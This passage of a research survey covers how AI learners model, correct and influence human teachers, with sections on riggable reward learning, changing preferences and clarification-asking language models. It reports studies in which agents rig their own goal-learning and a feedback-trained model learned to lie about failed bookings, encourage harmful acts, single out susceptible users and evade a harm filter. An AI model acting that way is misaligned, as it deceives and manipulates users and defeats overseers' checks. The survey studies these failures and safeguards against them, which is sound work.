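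Callaghan and colleagues model two biases that could affect the teacher. The representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge things by resemblance, would lead her to play cards that look like the rule. Confirmation bias, a tendency to look for what one already expects, would lead her to expect statements about the rule she has in mind, and so to misjudge what the learner knows when it talks about something else.

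The first bias can lead a teacher to waste many cards. Suppose she teaches the red and blue rule by placing a card with one solid red diamond in bin 1, which leaves 16 of the 24 rules. If she then adds a card with two solid red diamonds to the same bin, 14 rules remain, so the second card gives the learner only 0.19 bits. A card with two striped green ovals in bin 1 would leave eight rules and give the learner a full bit, the most that any second card could. But a green card is a poor illustration of a rule about red and blue, so a teacher who chooses cards by resemblance is unlikely to think of it.

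The learner tracks combinations of a rule and a model of the teacher. Each model has a certain strength of bias, and contains what a teacher with that bias would now think the learner believes. In essence, the update after each card is

b′(rule, teacher) ∝ P(card | rule, teacher) · b(rule, teacher)

The learner assigns more probability to the models of the teacher that predicted the card she played. It also updates the beliefs inside each model as that teacher would, including any bias. If the teacher keeps playing red diamonds, the models of a biased teacher become the most probable, and the learner infers that she probably thinks it has understood more than it has.

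The next step is to decide whether to correct her. For a feature f of the rule, such as "the rule is about colour", let b(f) be the learner's own belief and b_m(f) the belief that a teacher of type m attributes to it. Slightly simplified, a correction is worth

b(f) · Σ P(m) · b_m(f) · |b_m(f) − b(f)|

Suppose the learner gives colour a probability of 0.5. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the teacher being biased and believing that this figure is 0.9, and 0.2 to her having judged it correctly. The correction is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.14. If this exceeds a threshold that the researchers set by experiment, the learner makes what they call an understanding statement, telling the teacher that she seems to want it to know the rule is about colour, but that the rule could still be about fill. Otherwise it makes a single statement about whichever uncertainty would give it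 the most information if she resolved it.

The formula works less well when the teacher underestimates the learner. If the learner is certain about colour but the teacher thinks it assigns colour a probability of only 0.1, the gap is more than twice as large, yet the formula gives the correction a value of only 0.07.

This learner uses an interactive POMDP only to track beliefs. It doesn't plan by calculating what the teacher would do after each possible statement, which avoids most of the computation. The designers decided beforehand that the learner should make a correction when the gap is large enough, whereas Woodward and Wood had expected corrections to emerge from planning.

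### Separating what the learner says from when it says it

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and analysed the results of 30, leaving out three who hadn't understood the task and two whose program had malfunctioned. Each person taught one second-order learner and two zeroth-order learners. The second-order learner sometimes made two statements in a row, an understanding statement and an ordinary one. To keep it from having an advantage just because it gave more information, the researchers had both zeroth-order learners sometimes make two ordinary statements in a row. One did so whenever the second-order model would have issued a correction, and the other did so at random.

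They scored each card by how much information it gave the learner, as a share of what the best available card would have given. The two solid red diamonds would score 0.19.

To test the content of the corrections, the researchers compared the cards that people played after a pair of statements. These cards were significantly more informative with the second-order learner than with either of the other learners, including the one with the same timing. The random learner could use its pairs early, when many informative cards were still available, so the researchers left out its first rounds to make the comparison fair.

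The evidence on timing is harder to interpret. All three learners used an ordinary statement when they made only one. After such a statement, people played more informative cards with the two learners that used the second-order model's timing than with the random learner. But those two learners made single statements only when the model had found no misunderstanding, so people may have played better cards in those rounds because they were already teaching well.

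Better cards made little difference to the sessions as a whole. People needed fewer cards with the second-order learner than with the zeroth-order learner that shared its timing, but the overall test across the three learners fell just short of significance (p < 0.082). There was no significant difference in how long people thought about each card, how long the session took, or how many cards they played after the learner had learned the rule. People rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others) but were no more confident in what it knew. Many said they couldn't tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues think the game may have been too easy.

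The number of unnecessary cards matters most here, because a teacher with a more accurate picture of the learner should know when to stop. The understanding statement may have helped in a simpler way, by showing the teacher the rule she had in mind next to a rival she still had to rule out. That hint is useful even to a teacher who isn't mistaken about anything.

### Measuring an outdated picture in bits

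A teacher can also be wrong about the learner because she wasn't there when someone else taught it. Mirenzi and Admoni give the example of a family teaching a robot to set the table over a week. One person teaches it about the cutlery on Monday, another shows it where the mug goes on Thursday, and the first then repeats the lesson about the mug.

They call the teacher's error drift and measure it by comparing the range of possibilities that she thinks the robot is still considering with the range that it really is:

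drift = log₂(size of the range in her model / size of the robot's actual range)

The example of the teapot on one of 16 shelves shows how drift changes. Suppose that while the owner is out, her partner tells the robot that the teapot is on one of the lowest four shelves.

| What happens | Shelves the robot considers | Shelves she thinks it considers | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has taught it yet | 16 | 16 | 0 bits |
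| Her partner says "the lowest four" while she is out | 4 | 16 | 2 bits |
| She comes home and says "the lower eight" | 4 | 8 | 1 bit |
| The robot tells her it knows about the lowest four | 4 | 4 | 0 bits |

When she misses a lesson, the drift grows by the number of bits the robot gained from it. When she says "the lower eight", she thinks she has given the robot one bit, but it learns nothing. The wasted lesson still brings her model closer to the truth, lowering the drift by exactly the amount wasted. A true statement from the robot corrects her model in the same way without using up a lesson. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that a lesson always delivers at least the number of bits she expects minus the drift. After several people have taught the robot different things, however, the drift can exceed the value of any single lesson, and the bound no longer guarantees that the robot learns anything.

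In their setting, the teacher conveys a reward function by comparing pairs of examples, and the robot's understanding statements take the same form. From all the possible statements s, it picks the one with the highest value of

V̂_T(s), provided that V(s) = 0

V̂_T(s) is the share of possibilities that statement s would rule out in the robot's model of what the teacher believes about the robot. V(s) is the share it would rule out in the robot's own belief. The condition V(s) = 0 means that the robot may only tell the teacher things it has already learned, and it picks the one that would correct her most.

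They compare this rule with a simpler one, in which the robot reports its average belief without considering what the teacher knows. Suppose the reward function has two features, so each possible reward function is a direction on a circle. The teacher thinks the robot is still considering a range of 180 degrees, but a lesson she missed has narrowed this to 45 degrees at one end, so the drift is two bits. A statement centred on the robot's average belief excludes only directions more than 90 degrees from that average. It narrows the range she attributes to the robot from 180 degrees to 112.5, which removes 0.68 bits of drift. The second-order rule tilts the statement so that its boundary lies on the edge of the robot's own range, which removes all two bits.

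The simulations used four teachers who took turns of two rounds each and didn't see one another's lessons. At the start of each turn, the robot could make one statement. The table shows how many rounds the robot needed to reach a fixed level of agreement with the true reward function. The first and last rows repeat the earlier figures for learner-chosen questions and ideal teachers.

| Who chooses the examples | Rounds per dimension | Rounds for 20 dimensions |
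| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot | 1.6 | 32 |
| Teachers who hear nothing about one another's lessons | 1.1 | 22 |
| Teachers who hear second-order statements | 0.95 | 19 |
| Teachers who always know what the robot believes | 0.8 | 16 |

Even teachers with an outdated picture of the robot did better than a robot choosing its own questions, and the statements recovered about half of what the outdated picture had lost. Reports of the robot's average belief helped with ten dimensions, but with 20 or more they were no better than no report.

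These numbers don't include the effort of listening. With 20 dimensions, the teachers save three rounds but must take in about ten statements, which is worthwhile only if understanding a statement takes much less effort than preparing a lesson. The simulation also assumes that the robot has a perfect model of what each teacher thinks the robot knows, and that every teacher fully absorbs every statement.

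### Human teachers and a hidden partner

Mirenzi and Admoni then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants saw a picture of the correct arrangement and taught by building two arrangements, one better than the other. After every two rounds, a simulated co-teacher took over behind a screen, so participants knew that the robot had learned something but not what. Everyone taught under three conditions: second-order statements, reports of the robot's average belief, and no statements. The robot showed each statement as a pair of arrangements, and participants had to put it into their own words before continuing.

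The table gives the effect of second-order statements as the average within-person difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.30 means that about 62% of people would do better with the statements, and an effect of 0.07 means about 53%.

| Outcome | Compared with no statements | Compared with reports of average belief |
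| --- | --- | --- |
| How well the robot's final belief matched the true reward | 0.30 (p = 0.006) | 0.24 (p = 0.018) |
| How much the participant's own lessons improved the robot's choices | 0.24 (p = 0.038) | 0.07 (p = 0.476) |

The first outcome includes what the robot learned from the co-teacher, who gave half the lessons and always knew exactly what the robot believed. The second measures only the human's contribution, and on that measure the second-order statements were not significantly better than simple reports. The study therefore supports telling people what the robot has learned while they were away, but gives much weaker support to having the robot first work out what they believe. Participants also rated how much the robot had learned about each object, but the paper doesn't report whether the statements made these ratings more accurate.

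The study also does not show that a robot learns better when people choose the lessons than when it chooses its own questions. Participants completed two blocks with a robot that chose its own questions, but the paper's analysis excludes those blocks. The evidence for the advantage of human teaching comes from the simulations, whose teachers always pick the best lesson for the learner they believe they are teaching.

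The robot in this study also assumed that people took in everything it told them and updated their beliefs about it exactly as it would have. If someone misunderstood a statement about the cup, the robot would assume they had understood and move on. The card-game learner could have noticed the misunderstanding from the teacher's next lesson, but it had only 24 rules to consider and two biases to look for. A household robot would need both to handle preferences that don't fit on a short list and to find out whether its corrections had worked.

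The researchers told the teachers what to teach in the card game and the table-setting task. In the dish-stacking study, people decided for themselves, and one of the ten changed their mind several times, so Habibian and colleagues couldn't tell when the robot was ready. A correction helps a teacher who knows what she wants and is mistaken only about the robot. If she is still making up her mind, a robot that tells her what she seems to want may also influence her decision.

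## When the learner's questions change the teacher

If a robot points at the rug and waits, its owner may start to care about hidden dust just because the robot raised the subject. The methods described so far treat her wishes and habits as fixed while the learner probes them, as Sadigh and colleagues did with the drivers their car tested. In 2017, Cederborg called this assumption a "zero impact model" and left modeling the learner's influence on the teacher as an open problem. Cederborg added that even an imperfect model is an improvement if it predicts this influence better than "no effect" does.

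Researchers have since formalised two versions of the problem. A learner can influence which answer the teacher gives without changing what the teacher wants, or it can change what the teacher wants.

### Steering the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. Such an agent has a reason to steer its learning towards a goal that is easy to achieve. The paper calls a learning process "riggable" if it allows this.

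Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want goal A or goal B. It earns 10 for pursuing A and 1 for pursuing B, because B is harder. The owner will say truthfully which goal she wants, while her flatmate will say A regardless of what the owner wants. The designer has programmed the robot to adopt the first answer it hears.

| | Ask the owner | Ask the flatmate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the robot adopts A | 0.5 | 1 |
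| Average reward by the robot's own count | 5.5 | 10 |
| Average value to the owner, if the wrong goal is worth nothing to her | 5.5 | 5 |
| Information about her goal | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A robot that maximises its expected reward will ask the flatmate. It has a reason to prefer him only because its response model predicts his answer.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process as a rule ρ that gives the probability of each reward function R after the complete history h of the robot's actions and observations. In essence, the process is unriggable if the sum

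Σ P(h | π) · P(R | h, ρ)

is the same for every policy π the robot could follow. The sum runs over all possible histories, and gives the probability of ending up with R as the robot would calculate it beforehand. In the example, the probability of A is 0.5 under one policy and 1 under the other, so the process is riggable.

A learner that uses Bayes' rule with a single response model meets this condition. If the robot knows that the flatmate always says A, his answer leaves its belief at 0.5. Pursuing A is then worth 5 on average, so the robot does better to ask the owner. Problems arise when a robot predicts responses with one model and interprets them with another.

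This can easily happen in the rug example from the beginning. Suppose the robot correctly predicts that the owner will approve 88% of the time if it sweeps while she is out, but interprets her reaction as if she had watched it sweep. It starts with a 0.4 probability that she minds, which falls to 0.08 if she approves and rises to 0.83 if she doesn't. The average after her reaction is 0.88 × 0.08 + 0.12 × 0.83, or 0.17, so the robot can expect to "learn" that she doesn't mind by waiting until she leaves. A designer could create this mismatch by hand-coding the rule for interpreting feedback while letting the robot learn from experience to predict it.

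### Ruling it out, and the price

An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to try to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals but not the colours. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent swaps them, it will always be trying to lose, which is much easier than winning.

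They therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if it can be written as

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible environment, including the facts about the teacher, and η is a rule that gives the right reward function for each environment. The robot's actions affect how much it learns about μ, but not which goal is right. An assistance game has this property if the robot updates its beliefs correctly, because the human's goal is set before the game begins.

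Armstrong and colleagues tested the difference on a small grid, where a simulated child learns whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking a parent. The child gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money if the goal is banker, or 1 for reaching the stethoscope if the goal is doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent considers the two careers equally likely until it gets an answer, then adopts the first one it gets. The comparison agent treats whatever the mother would say as correct, whether or not it asks her.

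| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own count | Its reward by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows this | Walks to the mother, then to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

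When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking because an answer would remove the half credit it gives itself for the money. When only the mother would say "banker", it makes a trip to ask her, which leaves it worse off under both goals than going straight to the money.

The comparison agent relies on a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope in an hour's time can write its own. An agent told to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on gains nothing by doing so. More generally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines the right goal as the one the process would have reached under it:

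P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer has to define many things rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If people can modify the process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback for a household robot, whose owner will want to correct it in ways nobody foresaw. She may also change her mind: if the default policy is to ask her on Monday and she thinks differently on Tuesday, the robot will keep pursuing Monday's answer.

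### Planning around a person who learns

A robot can instead predict how its actions will change the person. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, include in the robot's planning state a set of numbers, θ, that represents her current understanding of the robot, her preferences or her goal. Unlike the preferences in an interactive POMDP, θ changes with experience:

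θ_next = f(θ_start, everything she has seen and done so far)

The researchers train a neural network to approximate f from recordings of people learning a task, without assuming that people learn by Bayes' rule or any other known method. They do assume that each recorded action was noisily rational given what the person believed at the time. The robot then plans as usual, except that it also predicts how each of its actions will change θ.

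Twelve people provided recordings for the main study. Ten others then steered a robot arm around four points on a table by moving a finger in front of a webcam. The arm consistently drifted to one side. In the teaching condition, its movement was an even blend of the person's command and the robot's own plan. The robot began by exaggerating the drift, which taught people to compensate for it. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones than when they learned alone (p = 0.001). But they didn't feel they had performed better or understood the arm better, perhaps because each attempt lasted only about a minute. Designers therefore can't rely on people's own reports to tell whether a robot has changed how they act.

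Tian and colleagues also simulated people whose goals could change. In one simulation, a person wanted to put an object in one of three trays and hadn't noticed that only one had room. The robot was rewarded for getting the object into the right tray with little intervention, not for changing her mind. A robot that could predict how her goal would shift pushed hard at first, until she wanted the right tray, and then needed to do little. A robot that assumed her goal was fixed pushed less, failed to change it, and eventually just carried out her commands.

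The robot with the more accurate model of the person influenced her more. This helped because the researchers stipulated that the robot knew which tray was right. If the robot had been wrong, the same plan would have moved her away from a good choice. A learner still trying to find out the teacher's goal has no correct value of θ to move her towards. Tian and colleagues also warn that if people have a particular bias, such as short-sightedness, the network would absorb it into its estimate of θ, and the robot could then influence them in unintended ways.

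### Which preferences should count

When a person's preferences can change, the instruction to maximise her reward becomes ambiguous. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has the usual states and actions, but its transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

determines both the next state of the world and the person's next "cognitive state" θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another.

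In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it predicts that they will interact for at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly use this objective.

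A more general theorem covers a person who has two possible sets of preferences and can't switch back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, causing the switch is optimal when the horizon is long enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cleaning is worth 1 to an owner who minds hidden dust, because she has to wait for the dustpan, and 2 to an owner who doesn't. If the robot can nag her until she stops minding, and the nagging does her a one-off harm of 5, then nagging gives a higher total value whenever more than five cleanings remain.

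A learner that plans only a short way ahead can still change its teacher for the worse. For example, a recommender that looks one step ahead will offer clickbait, which engages the user now but erodes their trust. It would have to plan further ahead to detect that loss.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences they use to judge the outcome.

| Preferences that judge the outcome | What can go wrong |
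| --- | --- |
| Those she has at each moment | The system makes her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections don't count, so changing her can pay even within one step |
| Those she has at the start | The system holds her to views she might come to question, and may make her unhappy later |
| Those she would have had without the system | It can't help her develop beyond that, and may still push her elsewhere |
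| Those she has at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the system | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | It still favours influence that pays at once, and is less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push her away from it |
| Every set she could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | The system may have to do nothing |

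A system judged by the teacher's starting preferences can still change them as a side effect of satisfying them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write, but once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10.

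The last objective in the table is their own proposal. It allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ she could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without making it worse for another. This permits influence that all her possible selves would welcome. In Bob's case, however, only doing nothing passes, because he objects to the conspiracy theories before the change and to their absence afterwards.

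Each failure in the table comes from a toy example, which proves that the objective can fail but not that it usually will. The researchers' more troubling point is that the mathematics doesn't determine which influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers could equally describe a music course that a student hates at first and is later glad to have taken. This difficulty remains even though the comparison assumes that the system knows all the person's possible preferences and how they change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and treats preferences as something people construct through experience, including their interactions with AI.

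### What happens when approval is the target

In these examples, somebody wrote down how the person would change, but a language model can also discover this by trial and error. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They collected conversations, trained the model towards those with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

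The conversations covered four situations, and the model learned a different tactic in each:

- When a booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see, the model claimed that it had made the booking or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users in a therapy-like chat wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use or theft, it encouraged them.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, because those who went ahead were in a better mood and gave better ratings.
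- When users asked about politics, it agreed with whatever views it could infer from the question, however extreme.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while treating everyone else properly. In effect, it had learned to predict how different types of user would respond, and used those predictions to choose whom to manipulate. It scored about the same on standard tests of flattery and toxicity as it had before training.

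Two safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in standard safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's test scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some situations. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

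These results show that training on approval can produce manipulation even if only a few users reward it. Williams and colleagues ran no experiments with real people, so the results don't show how many real users would reward manipulation. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. Exploratory training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm.

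OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *Position* (2026) cites such withdrawals as a sign that optimising for short-term approval can conflict with users' longer-term interests. But optimising for approval may not be the main cause of flattery in general. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the earlier evidence that training on human preferences strengthens flattery is mostly observational.

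In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving three open models three tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A later stage, which rewards answers a program can verify, produced a bigger rise than any of these four in one model, OLMo 3, which mirrored users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% after the later stage.

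A user may be right, so agreeing with them isn't always flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In three large collections of human preferences, people chose the more agreeable of two answers only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when a user made an invalid moral claim, people favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public rate answers, and the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values.

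The researchers also found that training a small model with an automated judge that rewarded qualities such as empathy led to 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than training it with a judge that played these qualities down. They had chosen the qualities because they were likely to have this effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before her message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

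These findings are compatible with those of Williams and colleagues. The three open models learned from stored pairs of better and worse answers, so during preference training they could not try a tactic on a user and be rewarded for it. The model in the Williams study could do this with simulated users in every cycle. A household robot that keeps learning from its owner's reactions could do it too.

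### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Carroll and colleagues define influence broadly: a system influences a person whenever her cognitive state develops differently than it would have without the system. This includes both a robot that tells its owner about moths breeding under the rug and one that nags her until she gives in. A designer who wants to allow the first and prevent the second needs to distinguish between kinds of influence.

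A robot informs its owner when it gives her accurate evidence and lets her decide what follows from it, as with the truthful corrections in the previous section. It persuades her when it openly gives her reasons to want or choose something else, and she can weigh and reject them. It manipulates her when its method works only because she doesn't notice it or can't assess it, as when the booking assistant hid the failed booking.

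A learner can manipulate its teacher without saying anything false. The model that left out the drawbacks of a harmful choice did not need to lie, and neither did the one that asked a user whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A robot could choose, from several true statements about dust, the ones most likely to make its teacher stop minding it. One way to detect this is to change which goal is easier for the robot and see whether it says something different. A robot that chooses the statement that will make its teacher's beliefs most accurate would not change what it says.

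The drifting arm is harder to classify. The robot misled people by making the drift look worse than it was, and they ended up with better control. Most people would probably accept this from a teacher, as they accept a driving instructor who exaggerates a danger. In the tray simulation, a robot that could speak would do better to tell the person that the other trays are full.

### Comparing the safeguards

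Fixing the goal independently of the robot's actions removes the robot's reason to manipulate the teacher's answer. But this protects the robot's goal, not the person. The system that encouraged the poet had a fixed goal and still changed him. Fixing the goal also disregards good reasons for changing one's mind, including those the robot provides.

A penalty for induced change protects the person more directly. The robot would maximise

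reward − λ · (difference between how she develops with the robot and how she would have developed without it)

Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated and penalised such shifts in recommender systems. Their own constraint, which forbids any difference, is the limiting case of a very large λ. It is hard to choose the right λ. In the nagging example, a one-off penalty of 20 would deter a robot that expects to do up to 25 cleanings, but a robot that expects to clean for years would nag anyway. The same penalty would also discourage the robot from mentioning the moths. The robot also has to estimate how she would have developed without it, which nobody can observe.

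Judging by the owner's earlier preferences would stop the nagging, because talking her out of minding hidden dust would not benefit her by those preferences. But it would also hold her to opinions she formed before she knew about the moths. Judging by the preferences she would have if well informed avoids this, but the designer then has to decide what she ought to know and how knowing it would change her. If the robot predicts those preferences itself, it may again be able to rig the process by favouring the prediction that is easiest to satisfy.

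A designer could also find out which kinds of influence the teacher accepts. She might welcome arguments about dust but object to being worn down. Carroll and colleagues' formal model can't represent this directly, because its reward functions score actions and their results but not the change from one set of preferences to another. They suggest extending the model so that its reward functions can score that change too. The teacher's answer could depend on how the robot asks, so the designer should collect it before the robot begins to learn from her.

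## Language models that anticipate their users

The learners in earlier sections mostly chose from a list of questions and expected one of a few answers. Someone who writes to a language model could want almost anything and reply with almost any sentence, so a designer can't write the response model by hand. Researchers have instead used a second language model to simulate the user during training, so that the first can learn which of its messages lead to good conversations.

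### Scoring a message by what follows

Language models often respond to an ambiguous request by assuming one meaning. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that ordinary preference training causes this, because annotators compare possible next messages without seeing what each would lead to. If a user asks about football, asking which sport she means looks incomplete beside a confident answer, even one about the wrong sport.

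Zhang and colleagues therefore score each message by how the exchange ends:

1. Take a query with several accepted answers, and imagine one user for each answer.
2. Generate six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have each simulated user reply to each question, and let the model answer again.
4. Score each question, and the direct answer, by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.
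5. Train the model to prefer messages with higher scores, and to answer directly if there is a tie.

Suppose a query about football champions has four accepted answers: the men's and women's champions in two sports. A direct answer satisfies one user in four. If the model asks which sport the user means and then names the men's champion, it satisfies two in four, so the question's value of information is 0.25. This calculation treats all four meanings as equally likely, so a model trained on such scores may ask too often when nearly everyone means the same thing. The only penalty for asking is that a direct answer wins ties, so the model will also ask when the gain is very small.

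The researchers tested three small open models on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table shows F1 scores, which fall if the model gives wrong answers or misses right ones.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, after further training on ordinary preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
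| Always asks, after further training on simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Some of this gain may come from the test's simulated user, GPT-4. It could see the answer the user was looking for, which a person asking a factual question doesn't know. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it. This might explain why asking for clarification also helped with unambiguous questions, where Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 to 42.9.

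The models learned what to ask better than when to ask. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, its score was only 24.3. In 53.7% of cases, its choice matched people's judgement of whether the question was ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

### Looking several turns ahead

Writing a document or a program usually takes more than one exchange. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a message m by the average outcome of the conversations that could follow it:

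MR(m | history, g) = E[ R*(history, m, future | g) ]

Here g is the user's goal, and R* scores the whole conversation:

R* = task success + rating of the interaction − min(λ · length, 1)

A language model supplies the rating, and λ sets the penalty for length. The researchers estimate the average by having GPT-4o-mini simulate a user with goal g and continue the conversation for a few turns. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between performance and computation.

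In one example, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote code that also removed common words, which the user didn't want. CollabLLM first asked how the function should work. Its questions scored lower than the code on immediate helpfulness, but higher under the reward that took later turns into account.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on tasks built from 100 articles, 600 coding problems and 200 maths problems. They compared the trained model with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions.

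| | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU, 0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in document tasks, rated by a language model (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Interactivity improved most, but the training reward included a language model's rating of interactivity. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. It also asked in 28% of cases that needed no clarification, up from 10%.

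In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

Several methods from 2026 reward individual turns as well as the final result. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives an example from maths tutoring in which the first turn earned the highest reward because it resolved an ambiguity early. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for the information it adds, and includes a term that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. This term targets the weakness in the model that Zhang and colleagues trained.

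Timing is still difficult when a task needs several questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests models on working out which thing a user is referring to, and counts how many questions an ideal questioner would need. When the ideal number was three, two reinforcement learning methods asked three questions and then answered correctly only 25% and 20% of the time. A model trained to imitate examples did so 48% of the time, and the best method 56%. Good timing isn't sufficient either, as *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the main difficulty is giving the right answer after the user has clarified.

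### What remains of the formal models

Some of this work uses the formal models directly. *IntentRL* (2026) describes an assistant that clarifies research requests as a POMDP, with the user's intent as the hidden state and questions as actions. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) includes an explicit response model,

U(reply | conversation, assistant's message, hidden task information)

and trains the assistant to revise its message by anticipating the reply. Its reward subtracts a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages, so a question has to be worth the user's effort.

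CollabLLM and the method of Zhang and colleagues also use a response model and assign a value to asking questions, but only during training. After training, the assistant writes its next message without simulating the user. AssistanceZero, by contrast, simulates possible continuations while it helps someone build a house. An assistant that doesn't simulate continuations during use can't easily switch to a different response model for an unusual user, and its designer can't inspect the reply it expected.

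These two methods also have no explicit belief over goals. If most simulated users who asked for the function wanted to keep common words, the assistant will tend to keep them. This tendency works like a prior, but it does not show how confident the assistant is or which answer would change its choice. In *IntentRL*, the hidden goal also stays fixed, as it does in an interactive POMDP.

These rewards don't require the assistant to model what the user thinks it knows. The person who had to repeat information presumably thought the assistant already had it. A reward for finishing quickly gives the assistant some reason to avoid such mistakes, but it gets little practice at correcting users' false beliefs about it unless the simulated users sometimes hold them.

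### Reporting a belief and acting on it

Language models may also learn about people's beliefs from ordinary text. Early tests of this ability often used stories from psychology, which a model could have seen in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later test designed to rule this out, on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance.

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) test separately whether a model can recognise what a person believes and whether it can use that belief to predict and judge what the person does. They wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and had people check them. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.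 Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
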